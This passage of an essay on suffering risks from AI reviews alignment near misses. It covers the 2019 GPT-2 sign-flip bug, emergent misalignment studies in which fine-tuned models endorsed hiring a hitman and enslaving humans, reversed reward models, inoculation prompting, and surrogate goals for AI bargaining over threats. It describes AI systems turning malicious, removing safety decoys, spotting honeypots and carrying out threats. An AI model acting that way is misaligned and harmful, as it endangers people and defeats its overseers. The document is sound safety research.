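| Condition | Suffering as a by-product of digital work | A threat carried out in a conflict | A near miss in alignment |
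|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vast numbers of digital minds can suffer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody can or will reverse the situation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The law ignores digital suffering | 0 | – | – |
| Powerful AI systems carry out threats against each other | – | 2 | – |
| An almost aligned AI system controls most resources | – | – | 3 |
| **Total distance** | **4** | **6** | **7** |

On these scores, the nearest route is suffering as a by-product of digital work. It requires no attacker or malfunction, and none of the three tests of AI models would give warning of it. In Srivastava's framework, it would count as harm from intended behaviour.

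All three routes share the first two conditions, so work on either could help against all of them. Part of the second can be tested. Inspectors could try to find and shut down a large hidden computing operation against the wishes of the company running it, with ordinary software in place of digital minds. If they failed, there would be reason to doubt that anyone could stop an operation running actual digital minds.

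The totals are crude, because two small changes are not necessarily as unlikely as one large one, but the choice of threshold matters most. If the funder raises it from 1,000 to 10,000, the by-product route may no longer reach it, because an employer gains nothing from making work more painful than necessary. Someone making a threat does gain from making the threat worse, so the nearest route to the more severe outcome could be a conflict.

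## How nearly successful alignment can produce the worst outcomes

In the running example, Programme A makes failure much rarer, but near misses make the suffering-heavy future slightly more likely. To see why near misses might happen, it helps to start with an AI system that nobody has tried to align.

An AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might kill everyone for raw materials, but it would have no reason to keep anyone alive in pain, because pain does not produce paperclips. By contrast, a system with an approximate version of human values has a reason to create minds, perhaps in enormous numbers, and has information about what people dread as well as what they want. If it uses that information wrongly, the result can be worse than if it had none.

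### Two kinds of near miss

The essayist Brian Tomasik illustrates the danger with an imaginary case called SignFlip. Engineers have given an AI system a perfect representation of human values, a function V that scores every possible future, and have told it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then flips the sign in the computer's memory, and the system maximises −V. It fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever people consider most terrible, and the outcome is worse the more accurately V represents human values.

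Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays. Human sign errors are harder to rule out, though separate teams could write V independently and compare their versions. In 2016, staff on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign asked their IT team about an email warning that hackers had tried to get into the account of its chairman, John Podesta. Charles Delavan, an aide, replied that it was "a legitimate email", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The email was a phishing attempt, and his reply helped the attackers get in. Either a correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

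In Tomasik's other case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI system to fill the universe with happy creatures. The system tries to, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the creatures suffer from something like severe depression or schizophrenia. The same resources would produce much less suffering than in SignFlip, because nothing is trying to maximise suffering. But the error seems more realistic, since it requires only a misunderstanding of a complicated subject.

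The two cases call for opposite precautions. A system that valued happiness and ignored suffering would be fairly safe in SignFlip, because its reversed version would only prevent happiness. The same system would be dangerous in MisconfiguredMinds, because it would create as many minds as it could. A system that aimed only to prevent suffering would have no reason to create minds, but its reversed version would maximize suffering, the worst possible outcome.

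Tomasik also asks whether giving an AI system a concern for suffering could do more harm than good. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. A system that opposes suffering can remove that millionth at best, while its reversed version would create the maximum. If q is the probability of a reversal, and the maximum counts as 1, expected suffering is:

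- Without the concern: 10⁻⁶
- With the concern: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

The concern for suffering therefore does more harm than good if q is above one in a million.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. The figure of 10⁻⁶ is only an illustration, and if the default were a thousandth of the maximum, the threshold would be one in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that a reversed system reaches the physical maximum, that no such disaster can happen without concern for suffering, and that happiness has no value. Tomasik does not treat the result as conclusive. He expects concern for suffering to do good among researchers who study these problems, but is less sure about writing it into an AI system.

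### How near-miss risk changes with effort

Tomasik suggests that near-miss risk peaks at some level of partial success in alignment research. The risk is close to zero if nobody does the research, because no AI system then comes near human values, and it is zero if the research succeeds perfectly. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, which shows that a government collects no tax revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between.

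A simple model with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose that alignment takes two steps. Developers must get a system to represent human values, and they must then get it to pursue those values without a serious error. If each step succeeds with probability e, then:

chance of a near miss = e(1 − e)

Raising e from 20% to 30% increases the chance of a near miss from 16% to 21%, while raising it from 70% to 80% reduces the chance from 21% to 16%. The same amount of progress can therefore do harm early on and good later.

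Alignment work of different kinds can also have different effects at the same point on the curve. Progress on the first step alone always makes near misses more likely, because more systems reach the second step and can fail there, while progress on the second step alone always makes them less likely. Someone worried about near misses can therefore favour work on preventing reversals and similar errors without opposing alignment research.

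The curve leaves out every other source of suffering. A paperclip maximiser might run painful simulations if they were useful to it, and nothing in its goals would stop it. A near-miss system might get enough right to avoid the worst agonies, or might misunderstand consciousness so badly that it created few minds able to suffer. Tomasik is not confident that near misses are worse overall than complete failures, but thinks cases close to SignFlip could be bad enough to make them worse overall, even if such cases are unlikely.

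### The 2019 sign error

Researchers at OpenAI once produced a small SignFlip by accident. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how they trained GPT-2, an early language model. People compared samples of text, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 learned to write text that the reward model scored highly. The researchers also used a "KL penalty", which lowered a text's score more the further it strayed from ordinary language. GPT-2 was supposed to maximise r − βK, where r is the reward, K is the distance from ordinary language and β is the weight of the penalty.

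A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually make a model write gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. In effect, GPT-2 maximised −r − βK, so it was trained to produce fluent text that people would dislike as much as possible. The instructions had told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the project's technical paper, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

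OpenAI describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting anyone rating text halt the training, just as the Andon cord in Toyota's factories lets any worker stop the production line.

The bug was harmful because the rest of the system worked. The reward model had learned what people disliked, and the penalty kept the text readable. But the output was "maximally bad" only by the standard of people's ratings, and obscene text is far from the worst thing that could happen to anyone.

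People disagree about how much we can learn from this accident about more powerful systems. In an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant argued that the worst outcome requires an AI system that is almost perfect apart from one error, which suggests a probability near zero. Another estimated a less than one in a million chance that a system trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before its developers noticed. In that participant's experience, models with a reversed reward usually fail to learn anything.

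A third participant lowered their estimate from roughly one in 3,000 to about one in 30,000, but would not go much lower because the mistake had already happened once at a major AI company.

The argument about training from scratch is weaker for current models, because developers usually apply rewards to a model that has already learned much from text, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Still, a model that suddenly behaved as badly as possible would be easy to notice unless it hid the change. Even a chance of one in 30,000 is only a thirtieth of the 0.1 percentage points that Programme A adds to the probability of the suffering-heavy future, so a sign flip would need a loss of 30,000, instead of 1,000, to add as much to expected loss. A funder who accepts the figures for Programme A must therefore also worry about other near misses, or believe that a sign flip would be far worse than the table assumes.

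### Separation from the worst designs

In *Hyperexistential separation*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) proposed a general precaution against such errors. He calls an AI system a "hyperexistential risk" if its outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. The principle is that developers should choose designs far from any such system. A system that maximises an exact representation of human values, V, violates this principle because changing a single sign would make it maximise −V.

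Extortion is also a danger. If a system's values specify the worst possible future, anyone who wants to blackmail it can work out which threat would be most effective. Carrying out that threat would bring about the outcome the system was meant to avoid.

Yudkowsky does not think developers can keep the same distance from ordinary extinction, because any AI system powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its safeguards failed. A calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is similarly close in design to one that answers −34, and engineers accept this and simply try to prevent the error. Outcomes worse than death should be easier to stay away from, because most simple goals would lead an AI system to kill people and far fewer would lead it to torment them.

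One apparent solution is to add a decoy by replacing V with U = V + W, where W treats some harmless event as the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is someone making a piece of paper with a particular long number written on it. If the sign flips, the system covers the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. A blackmailer would also threaten to make the paper instead of threatening to hurt people.

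However, a capable system would have a reason to remove W. Nobody would make the paper unless W existed, so the easiest way to prevent this supposedly terrible event is to build a successor without W. The successor would have only V, and the original danger would return.

A more careful decoy would be an event that nobody minds and that would happen anyway, so deleting W would not prevent it. The event's weight would have to be small enough that the system made only a slight effort to prevent it and did not neglect everything people care about. Yudkowsky calls this "a patch to the patch" and prefers the deeper solution of never giving an early system a complete account of human values, and above all leaving out the parts about what is worse than death. Such a system would carry out limited tasks and avoid large side effects that its operators had not approved.

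Yudkowsky suggests giving "dead" and "worse than dead" the same label when a system learns from examples. If both are labeled "bad", a system that reverses the labels has no direct way to pick out the worst outcomes.

A single label would hide the benefit of Programme B from a human funder, but it is a safety feature in an AI system, because a system whose goals do not distinguish between the outcomes cannot aim for the worse one. However, such a system also cannot help people avoid the worse outcome.

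This precaution is less effective for language models, which learn from human writing what people fear most. Labels may affect what a model aims for, but they do not remove that knowledge. Yudkowsky also warns that a simple error might turn a system's goals towards V even after people have merged the labels.

### How small an error is enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how accurate an AI system's values must be to rule out catastrophe. In the model, people give each state of the world a score f, and the system gives it a score g. Developers can check only that g is similar to f before they release the system. In the paper's terms, g is catastrophic if the expected value of f falls to its lowest possible level as the system becomes more powerful.

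In the simplest version, there are N possible states, with scores between 0 and 1, and the developers' check allows g to differ from f in a share β of them. If people consider no state perfect, and do not rate every state equally, some catastrophic g passes the check whenever:

β ≥ 1/N

The check therefore has to rule out even a single mistake. In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction:

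| State | Human score | Score from a catastrophic system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system agrees with people about three of the four states, but it will cause the crash because it gives the crash the highest score. With 20 switches there would be more than a million states, and a single wrong score could still be enough to cause a crash.

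The check can be less strict if people consider some states perfect. With M perfect states, and at least three different scores overall, a catastrophic g can pass only if β is at least (M + 1)/N. If 50 states out of 1,000 are perfect, the system would have to misjudge at least 51 states, including all the perfect ones and the worst one. If it judged even one perfect state correctly, it might choose that state instead of the worst one.

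Cross and colleagues prove a stronger result for a world that varies continuously. Suppose the check allows only small disagreements, except in a tiny share of cases. Some catastrophic g will pass, however small the developers make the allowed disagreements and the share of exceptions. The proof adds a very narrow spike to the human scores over the worst state. Testers who sample states at random will almost never land on the spike, but a powerful system will look for it.

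The third version of the model is closer to MisconfiguredMinds. The system values everything people value but makes different trade-offs. For example, a restaurant's AI system that values the number of meals it serves and how much customers enjoy them may still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice enjoyment completely. Cross and colleagues show that the result can be as bad as the worst outcome in which improving one thing would require giving up some of another. This is usually not the worst outcome of all, although it can be if the set of possible combinations has an unusual shape.

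Cross and colleagues acknowledge that these theorems prove that catastrophic systems can pass the check, not that training is likely to produce one. In the railway example, if a random error raises the score of one of the four states to 1, the system chooses that state, and the chance of a crash is one in four. With a million states and only one worst state, the chance would be one in a million, so random errors would rarely lead to the worst outcome.

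Limiting how hard a system searches would reduce the danger further. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose at random from a top-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the best one. With a million actions, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% has a one in 10,000 chance of choosing any particular bad action in that group.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on language models suggest that errors in training are not always random. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

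The model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues report that it recommended that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman, and that it called for AI to enslave humans. On eight selected questions, another AI model judged 20% of its answers to be misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The researchers first reported this effect in February 2025 and named it "emergent misalignment".

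Betley and colleagues compared the result with three other kinds of training. One set of models was trained on secure code, another was trained to comply with harmful requests, and a third was trained on the same insecure code but with users who had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. None became similarly misaligned. They infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content.

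In another experiment, researchers instructed an AI model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it write lists of numbers, which often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then removed the instructions and trained GPT-4o on the lists alone. GPT-4o gave some misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had a similar format to the training data. Models trained on numbers written without those instructions showed almost no misalignment.

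Some answers are especially relevant to s-risks. Most research on misalignment concerns systems that might harm people as a means to another goal, such as survival. But a referee in the article's *Peer Review File* pointed out that some answers declared pleasure in human suffering, as if harm were an end in itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Agenda* lists the article under "Preventing Malevolent AI".

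Betley and colleagues replied that they deliberately avoided saying that the models have goals. For example, telling a model that an answer would gain or lose points made no important difference to its behaviour. A model that sometimes writes cruel answers may be playing a character. The experiments are therefore a long way from SignFlip, in which a system pursues the worst outcome persistently and well.

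### Disputes about how broad the effect is

The rates vary widely between models, training data and questions. The table combines results from Betley and colleagues with some from a later study by Chua and co-authors, which the *Peer Review File* summarises.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | about 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bad medical advice | 48% |
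| GPT-4.1 | Bad legal advice | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad medical advice | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad legal advice | 5% |

The choice of questions also matters. Betley and colleagues tested a further set of questions, fixed in advance, to check that the effect was not limited to the original eight. A second referee objected that the rates on these questions were around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The researchers answered that the newer GPT-4.1 had much higher rates. Elsewhere, a critic noted that GPT-4o's rate on these questions was only 5.7%, about the same as the 5.2% for a version trained to comply with harmful requests.

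The same critic doubts that the effect is broad. Bad medical advice leads to high rates of bad advice about other subjects, but both are advice. The step from insecure code to personal advice is much larger, and outside the selected questions for GPT-4o, the rates were mostly around 5%. A researcher who worked on the advice experiments replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending murder is also a large step. Their disagreement is partly about what counts as a different subject, but the critic is right that the headline figure of 20% exaggerates how reliably the effect appears.

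This misalignment also seems to require a lot of bad data. In a follow-up study that Betley and colleagues cite, it appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code, or at least 25% contained bad medical advice. A few careless mistakes in a large dataset would probably not be enough to cause it.

More hopefully, if bad traits come together, good ones may too, and training a model to behave well in one area could improve its behaviour in many others. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* accepts this as modest good news about fairly weak systems but gives two reasons why it may not help with superintelligence. First, the model's idea of goodness is probably an approximation. An earlier model, for example, refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. Second, a system may not act on its idea of goodness, particularly as it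 becomes more capable and faces new situations.

The first reason concerns a near miss, in which a very powerful system pursues an approximate idea of goodness and could end up somewhere like MisconfiguredMinds. If good and bad behaviour also depend on the same few internal features, as some of the follow-up research suggests, then whatever makes good behaviour spread could also spread a reversal from good to bad.

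### Reversed reward models

The closest recent evidence on such a reversal concerns the reward models that developers use to train other AI systems. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took two leading reward models originally trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. They trained each one on 1,000 more comparisons about medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. They then tested the models on pairs of answers in eight areas, including law, sport and home safety.

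The original models never preferred the harmful answer. After the extra training, the Llama-based model preferred it in 86% to 97% of pairs from the seven areas it had not trained on. A control model that learned to prefer politer medical advice chose the harmful answer in only about 10% of pairs. The reversed models kept most of their general ability, losing about five points out of 84 on a standard test, so someone who looked only at the overall score might not notice the problem.

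This resembles the 2019 bug, with wrong labels in place of a wrong sign in the code, but it is not a true reversal from V to −V. The original model scored harmful answers about 37 points below sound ones on average, while the reversed models scored them only about 3 or 4 points above. Most of that change came from the gap between good and bad answers shrinking, which also happened in the control model. The harmful labels then made the small remaining gap favor harmful answers.

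The effect was also much weaker on open-ended questions, where the reversed Llama models preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. On a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, the figures were 1% and 18%. Puri and Prakash deliberately made all 1,000 labels wrong, which is more like sabotage than an ordinary accident. Even so, the result makes it harder to assume that a lot of good training data protects a reward model from a little bad data.

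### Whether more alignment work raises the risk

None of this evidence shows where current research is on Tomasik's curve. Gloor and Baumann discussed this question in the comments on *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. Gloor argued that the worst kinds of failure, which may account for most of the expected harm, would not arise if nobody tried to align AI. In Gloor's view, the main danger is that alignment "works well in some respects" but produces an overall result nobody planned. Gloor therefore favoured research on bargaining and threats, and on ways to use powerful AI safely before anyone has fully specified human values.

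Baumann was less sure, because a completely misaligned system could also cause vast suffering, either as a by-product of its goals or through conflicts with aligned systems. Some partly aligned designs might be worse than either extreme, but others might be more benign, and it is not obvious that alignment work makes the bad ones more likely. Even if it generally does, Baumann added, some alignment work is already under way, so further work could make near misses either more or less likely.

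The two-step model can represent both of Baumann's doubts. Suppose a near miss has a 2% chance of leading to a suffering-heavy future, and a fully aligned system has a 0.1% chance. The last two columns give the total chance of such a future under different assumptions about an indifferent system, one that fails at the first step. All the numbers are again invented.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of a near miss | Total if an indifferent system has a 0.5% chance | Total if an indifferent system has a 2% chance |
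|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% | 0.50% | 2.00% |
| 20% | 16% | 0.72% | 1.92% |
| 40% | 24% | 0.80% | 1.70% |
| 60% | 24% | 0.72% | 1.32% |
| 80% | 16% | 0.48% | 0.78% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

If indifferent systems are fairly safe in this respect, as Gloor's argument implies, progress increases the danger until each step has about a 40% chance of success, and the danger stays above its starting level until that chance reaches about 79%. If indifferent systems are as dangerous as near misses, progress reduces the danger from the start, even while near misses become more common. An increase like the one under Programme A can therefore happen only if near misses are worse than complete failures and alignment research still has a long way to go.

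## Safety work that makes failures less severe

If alignment research can make near misses more common before it makes them rarer, a funder worried about the suffering-heavy future may want to fund other work. Researchers have proposed alternatives since 2016, though some of the early ideas now seem impractical even to the people who proposed them. Most current work tries to prevent AI systems from acquiring cruel motives or to prevent conflicts between AI systems from ending in deliberate harm.

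### Fail-safe measures

Gloor proposed two ways to make a loss of control less severe. The first is a backup goal. Developers give a system an ambitious main goal and a set of safety criteria, and a simpler, more modest goal takes over if the main one fails the criteria. The second is a dummy goal, which developers use for testing. It should be easy to program and demanding enough for developers to measure progress, but fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly becomes powerful and keeps pursuing it.

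Baumann's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* develops both ideas. Writing the two goals as a single rule might give the system less reason to resist the switch:

U = U₁ if the safety criteria hold, and U₂ if they don't

However, if U₂ is easier to score highly on, the system gains by breaking the criteria on purpose. People with different values would also have to agree on the criteria. A dummy-goal test that is simple enough to be harmless may be too simple to reveal what an advanced system can do.

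Baumann also suggests penalising a system for causing suffering. Suppose the penalty is a million points and every new factory earns one point. A system that can build more than a million factories will accept the penalty. No finite penalty is safe if the system's other goals have no upper limit.

Baumann also suggests honeypots, which are tempting opportunities that trigger a shutdown if the system takes them. For example, a honeypot might appear to let the system gain power through extortion, but a very capable system would probably recognise the trap.

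A system that is blocked from doing one harmful thing tends to do the most similar thing that its rules still allow. This makes blocking a poor way to align a system, because the substitute is usually no closer to what people want. But the case for blocking is stronger when the aim is to make failures less severe, because if the blocked behaviour was among the worst possible, the substitute will probably be less terrible.

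Gloor also recommended focusing on the type of AI whose failure would be worst, and suspected that systems with easily satisfied goals were the most dangerous. A paperclip maximiser needs nearly all its resources to make paperclips, but a system whose only goal is to protect one paperclip has almost all its resources left over and might use them to run research simulations containing many suffering minds.

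In comments on *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Gloor later called most of the 2016 proposals inapplicable and "way too 'clumsy'" compared with the best alignment approaches, and disliked many of Baumann's proposals for similar reasons. This criticism seems right for current systems, because several of the proposals assume that programmers write down a system's goals, whereas language models learn most of their tendencies from training data.

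### Malicious traits

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* therefore concentrates on training. Its premise is that a misaligned AI system that is indifferent to people is better than a malicious one. The Center is most concerned about spite (a willingness to accept losses to make others worse off), sadism, and punitiveness. People with these traits have caused great suffering when they held power, and the Center expects that a powerful AI system with similar traits could produce outcomes much worse than the destruction of everything valuable.

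In the running example, work that made malicious systems indifferent would have the same effect as Programme B, because it would turn suffering-heavy futures into extinction. It would not reduce suffering that an indifferent system causes as a by-product.

The Center used to concentrate on measuring such traits and now mostly studies how they arise. It thinks of a model as containing many "personas", or bundles of traits that tend to occur together in human writing. Rewarding one trait can bring out the rest of the bundle, which may explain emergent misalignment. Developers can't rely on removing harmful examples from the training data to prevent it, because harmless data can also cause it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Woodruff (2025) trained GPT-4.1 only to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture, and the model then gave misaligned answers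 15.9% of the time.

Training on competitive games is another possible source of spite. When two players divide ten points, every point one gains is a point the other loses, so training rewards a model equally for wanting points and for wanting its opponent to have none. The two motives lead to different choices only in other situations. For example, if a model can choose between five points for each player and four for itself with none for the other, a selfish model takes the five, while a spiteful one may take the four. The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied whether training on games like this makes models spiteful elsewhere, but it had not published the results at the time of its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*.

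### Inoculation prompting

The Center's best-developed technique against unwanted traits is inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inoculation Prompting*. It is useful when training data teach a model something valuable along with something harmful:

1. Write a short instruction that asks for the harmful trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
2. Add the instruction to every training example.
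3. Train the model on these examples.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction during training told the model to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. The method also reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. The researchers think a cruel answer is unsurprising after an instruction to be cruel, so training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. This would also explain why insecure code did little damage in earlier experiments where the user had asked for it.

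Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, give a rule for choosing the instruction. The more strongly it brings out the harmful trait before training, the less of that trait the model should show afterwards. Suppose, hypothetically, that the training answers show the trait 80% of the time and the untrained model shows it 5% of the time, so training has to raise the rate by 75 percentage points. If the instruction alone raises the rate to 70%, training has only 10 points left to add. Developers can measure this effect before training, so they can compare many instructions without training a model on each. The instruction should not also bring out the useful trait, because training would then have less of that trait to add.

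Inoculation doesn't remove the harmful trait. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models rarely misbehaved by default but readily did so when told "You are evil." Instructions to write insecure code, or even secure code, also brought back some of the misalignment. This matters a lot for preventing rare disasters, since someone will probably give a widely used model such a prompt eventually.

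In later work from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Riché and Warncke found another side effect. A model can associate everything it learns with the added instruction, so the useful trait also weakens once the instruction is gone. Rewording the instruction from one example to the next restored the useful trait but also brought back some of the harmful one. Some of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come merely from testing a model with prompts that differ from those used in training.

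Two refinements from 2026 address these problems. In one, stratified inoculation prompting, developers pick out examples they are confident are safe and pair them with varied, ordinary prompts instead. This reduced the leftover misbehaviour to the level of a model trained on clean data. Knowing that 5% of the examples were safe was enough, provided developers repeated those examples until they filled a quarter of the training positions.

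The other refinement is for traits that no instruction brings out. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the usual instructions often failed to produce bad medical advice or broader misalignment, perhaps because the original models refused. The researchers tried ten rewordings, and the best was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." An inoculation adapter replaces the instruction with a small set of extra weights trained to produce the harmful trait. Developers attach the adapter while they train the model on the mixed data, then remove it.

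The adapters were better than four other methods at keeping the useful trait while suppressing the harmful one, and they produced fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. But the size of the improvement was uncertain, and versions that kept more of the useful trait generally suppressed less of the harmful one.

### How conflict could lead to deliberate harm

An AI system may hurt people on purpose to carry out a threat, even if it isn't cruel. Successful alignment gives an unscrupulous opponent something to threaten, because threatening to torture people could influence a system that cares about them but would not influence a paperclip maximiser.

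*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how even capable AI systems might end up carrying out harmful threats instead of reaching a deal. Suppose two systems are dividing a resource, and each can build a successor that will demand 60% of it whatever happens. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may build such a successor before either finds out. The successors' demands then add up to 120%, and neither can back down.

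Each system could instead promise to drop its demand if the other's turned out to be incompatible. But that promise would give the other side a strong reason to demand more, so both may prefer to make demands they can't withdraw. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"* argues that "equilibrium selection", game theorists' usual term for this difficulty, doesn't explain it.

### A threat with a surrogate goal

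A surrogate goal is meant to make failed threats harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants a rival, Bob, to leave the local market. She tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business if he stays. Bob can tell his agent in advance to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements, so that she can threaten to burn the money instead.

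To illustrate who gains, suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $500 and be worth $300 to Alice, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000. Suppose also that his agent gives in to 60% of such threats.

| Alice's threat | Bob's expected loss | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spend $100 on advertisements | $700 | $140.00 |
| Burn $100 | $300 | $140.00 |
| Burn $99 | $300 | $140.40 |

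With advertisements, Bob's expected loss is 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 700, and Alice's expected gain is 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = 140. If she threatens to burn money instead, Bob loses nothing when his agent refuses, so his expected loss falls to 0.6 × 500 = 300. Alice does equally well with either threat, so she has no reason to switch. In the last row, Bob's agent treats burning $99 like $100 of advertising, so Alice does slightly better by threatening to burn money.

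Bob still gives in as often as before. Telling his agent never to give in might discourage Alice from making threats, but if she has already committed to them or doesn't believe him, he will lose $1,000 every time. With a surrogate goal, he doesn't have to guess how she will respond to defiance, and she is no worse off.

It does require Alice to believe Bob. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that his agent is bluffing and would ignore any threat to burn money. She then expects the new threat to work only 54% of the time, and will prefer it only if it costs her less than about $48. DiGiovanni suggests offering such a discount to compensate a threatener for this risk. But a large discount makes threats more profitable and may attract more of them. Alternatively, the parties could make promises whose violation others can detect afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, by Sauerberg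 and Oesterheld, studies such promises mathematically.

The example also assumes that Alice doesn't enjoy hurting Bob. If she values each dollar he loses at five cents, threatening him with advertisements is worth an extra 0.4 × 0.05 × 1,000 = $20 to her, and she will switch only if the new threat costs less than $50. A very spiteful opponent might never switch. Surrogate goals therefore work better if other people have kept spite out of AI systems.

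### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat the two sorts of threat alike. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. They compared four methods:

- explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt;
- training the model to respond to threats to burn money as it had responded to ordinary ones;
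- a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation;
- the same procedure with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

The fresh conversation matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that only money is at stake. The surrogate goal would then lose its credibility.

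Training and the three-step procedure matched the original responses about equally well, and far better than the prompt did. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, money was at risk but nobody had made a threat, so a surrogate goal should not have affected the model's choices. The three-step procedure changed those choices by 1% to 5%, depending on the model, training changed them by about 9%, and the simple prompt without step-by-step reasoning changed them by more than 10%. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests, mostly because the model refused to answer.

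The experiments tested only the target's behavior, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse, while a real agent might call the police or run advertisements of its own, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The models are also old, and the training experiments used GPT-3.5. In early trials, even the stronger models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until the researchers told them not to.

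### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. What makes it "safe" is that it does so however the parties would otherwise have bargained. In DiGiovanni's notation, p is the list of strategies that the parties would originally have followed, and f is a rule that changes them. The rule is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in the set of strategies under consideration:

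each party's payoff under f(p) ≥ the same party's payoff under p

The parties therefore don't have to agree on what would be fair, which is often the hardest part of a negotiation.

Renegotiation is another example. Suppose systems A and B are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands are incompatible, so B sets off the device. With renegotiation, both make the same demands but add a clause saying that if the talks fail, they will try to take control without using a doomsday device. Each side's clause applies only if the other side has added one too. The parties could also agree to simulate a war and accept the result.

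The definition covers only the parties' payoffs. If neither A nor B cares about people, their agreement could protect both parties and leave everyone else no better off. The technique is most useful to people if at least one party represents their interests, or if harm to people also lowers the parties' payoffs.

### Three obstacles to adoption

An agreement that would benefit everyone may still fail if each party expects to do better by staying out of it. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk described three obstacles of this kind.

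One problem is that making failure less severe can tempt a party to demand more. Suppose A can have 50 points for certain, or ask for 60 with an 85% chance of success. If failure means a war that costs A 100 points, asking for 60 is worth 0.85 × 60 − 0.15 × 100 = 36, so A settles for 50. If failure means a simulated war that leaves A with 25 points, asking for 60 is worth 54.75, so A asks for 60. B can foresee this and may refuse to take part.

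B would have less reason to refuse if A demanded the same amount whether or not B took part. Some researchers want a stricter condition, that A should demand what it would have demanded if it had known all along that B would not take part. Otherwise A might commit to demanding 60 because it expects the simulated war, then meet an opponent who prefers a real one.

Refusing an agreement to settle a conflict less destructively can also make a system look aggressive and ready to fight, so others may give way to it. A possible answer is to offer such agreements only to opponents that don't bargain harder against systems willing to accept them. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this may not work if a system knows little about its opponent except whether it accepts such agreements, because the system could then treat acceptance as a sign of weakness.

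The third obstacle is that there may be several possible agreements. If A favours one that gives it 40 points and B 20, and B favours the reverse, they have a new bargaining problem in place of the old one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each will prefer to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee itself the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. If the parties are dividing 100 points, this may be as little as zero, which is still far better than losing 100 in a war.

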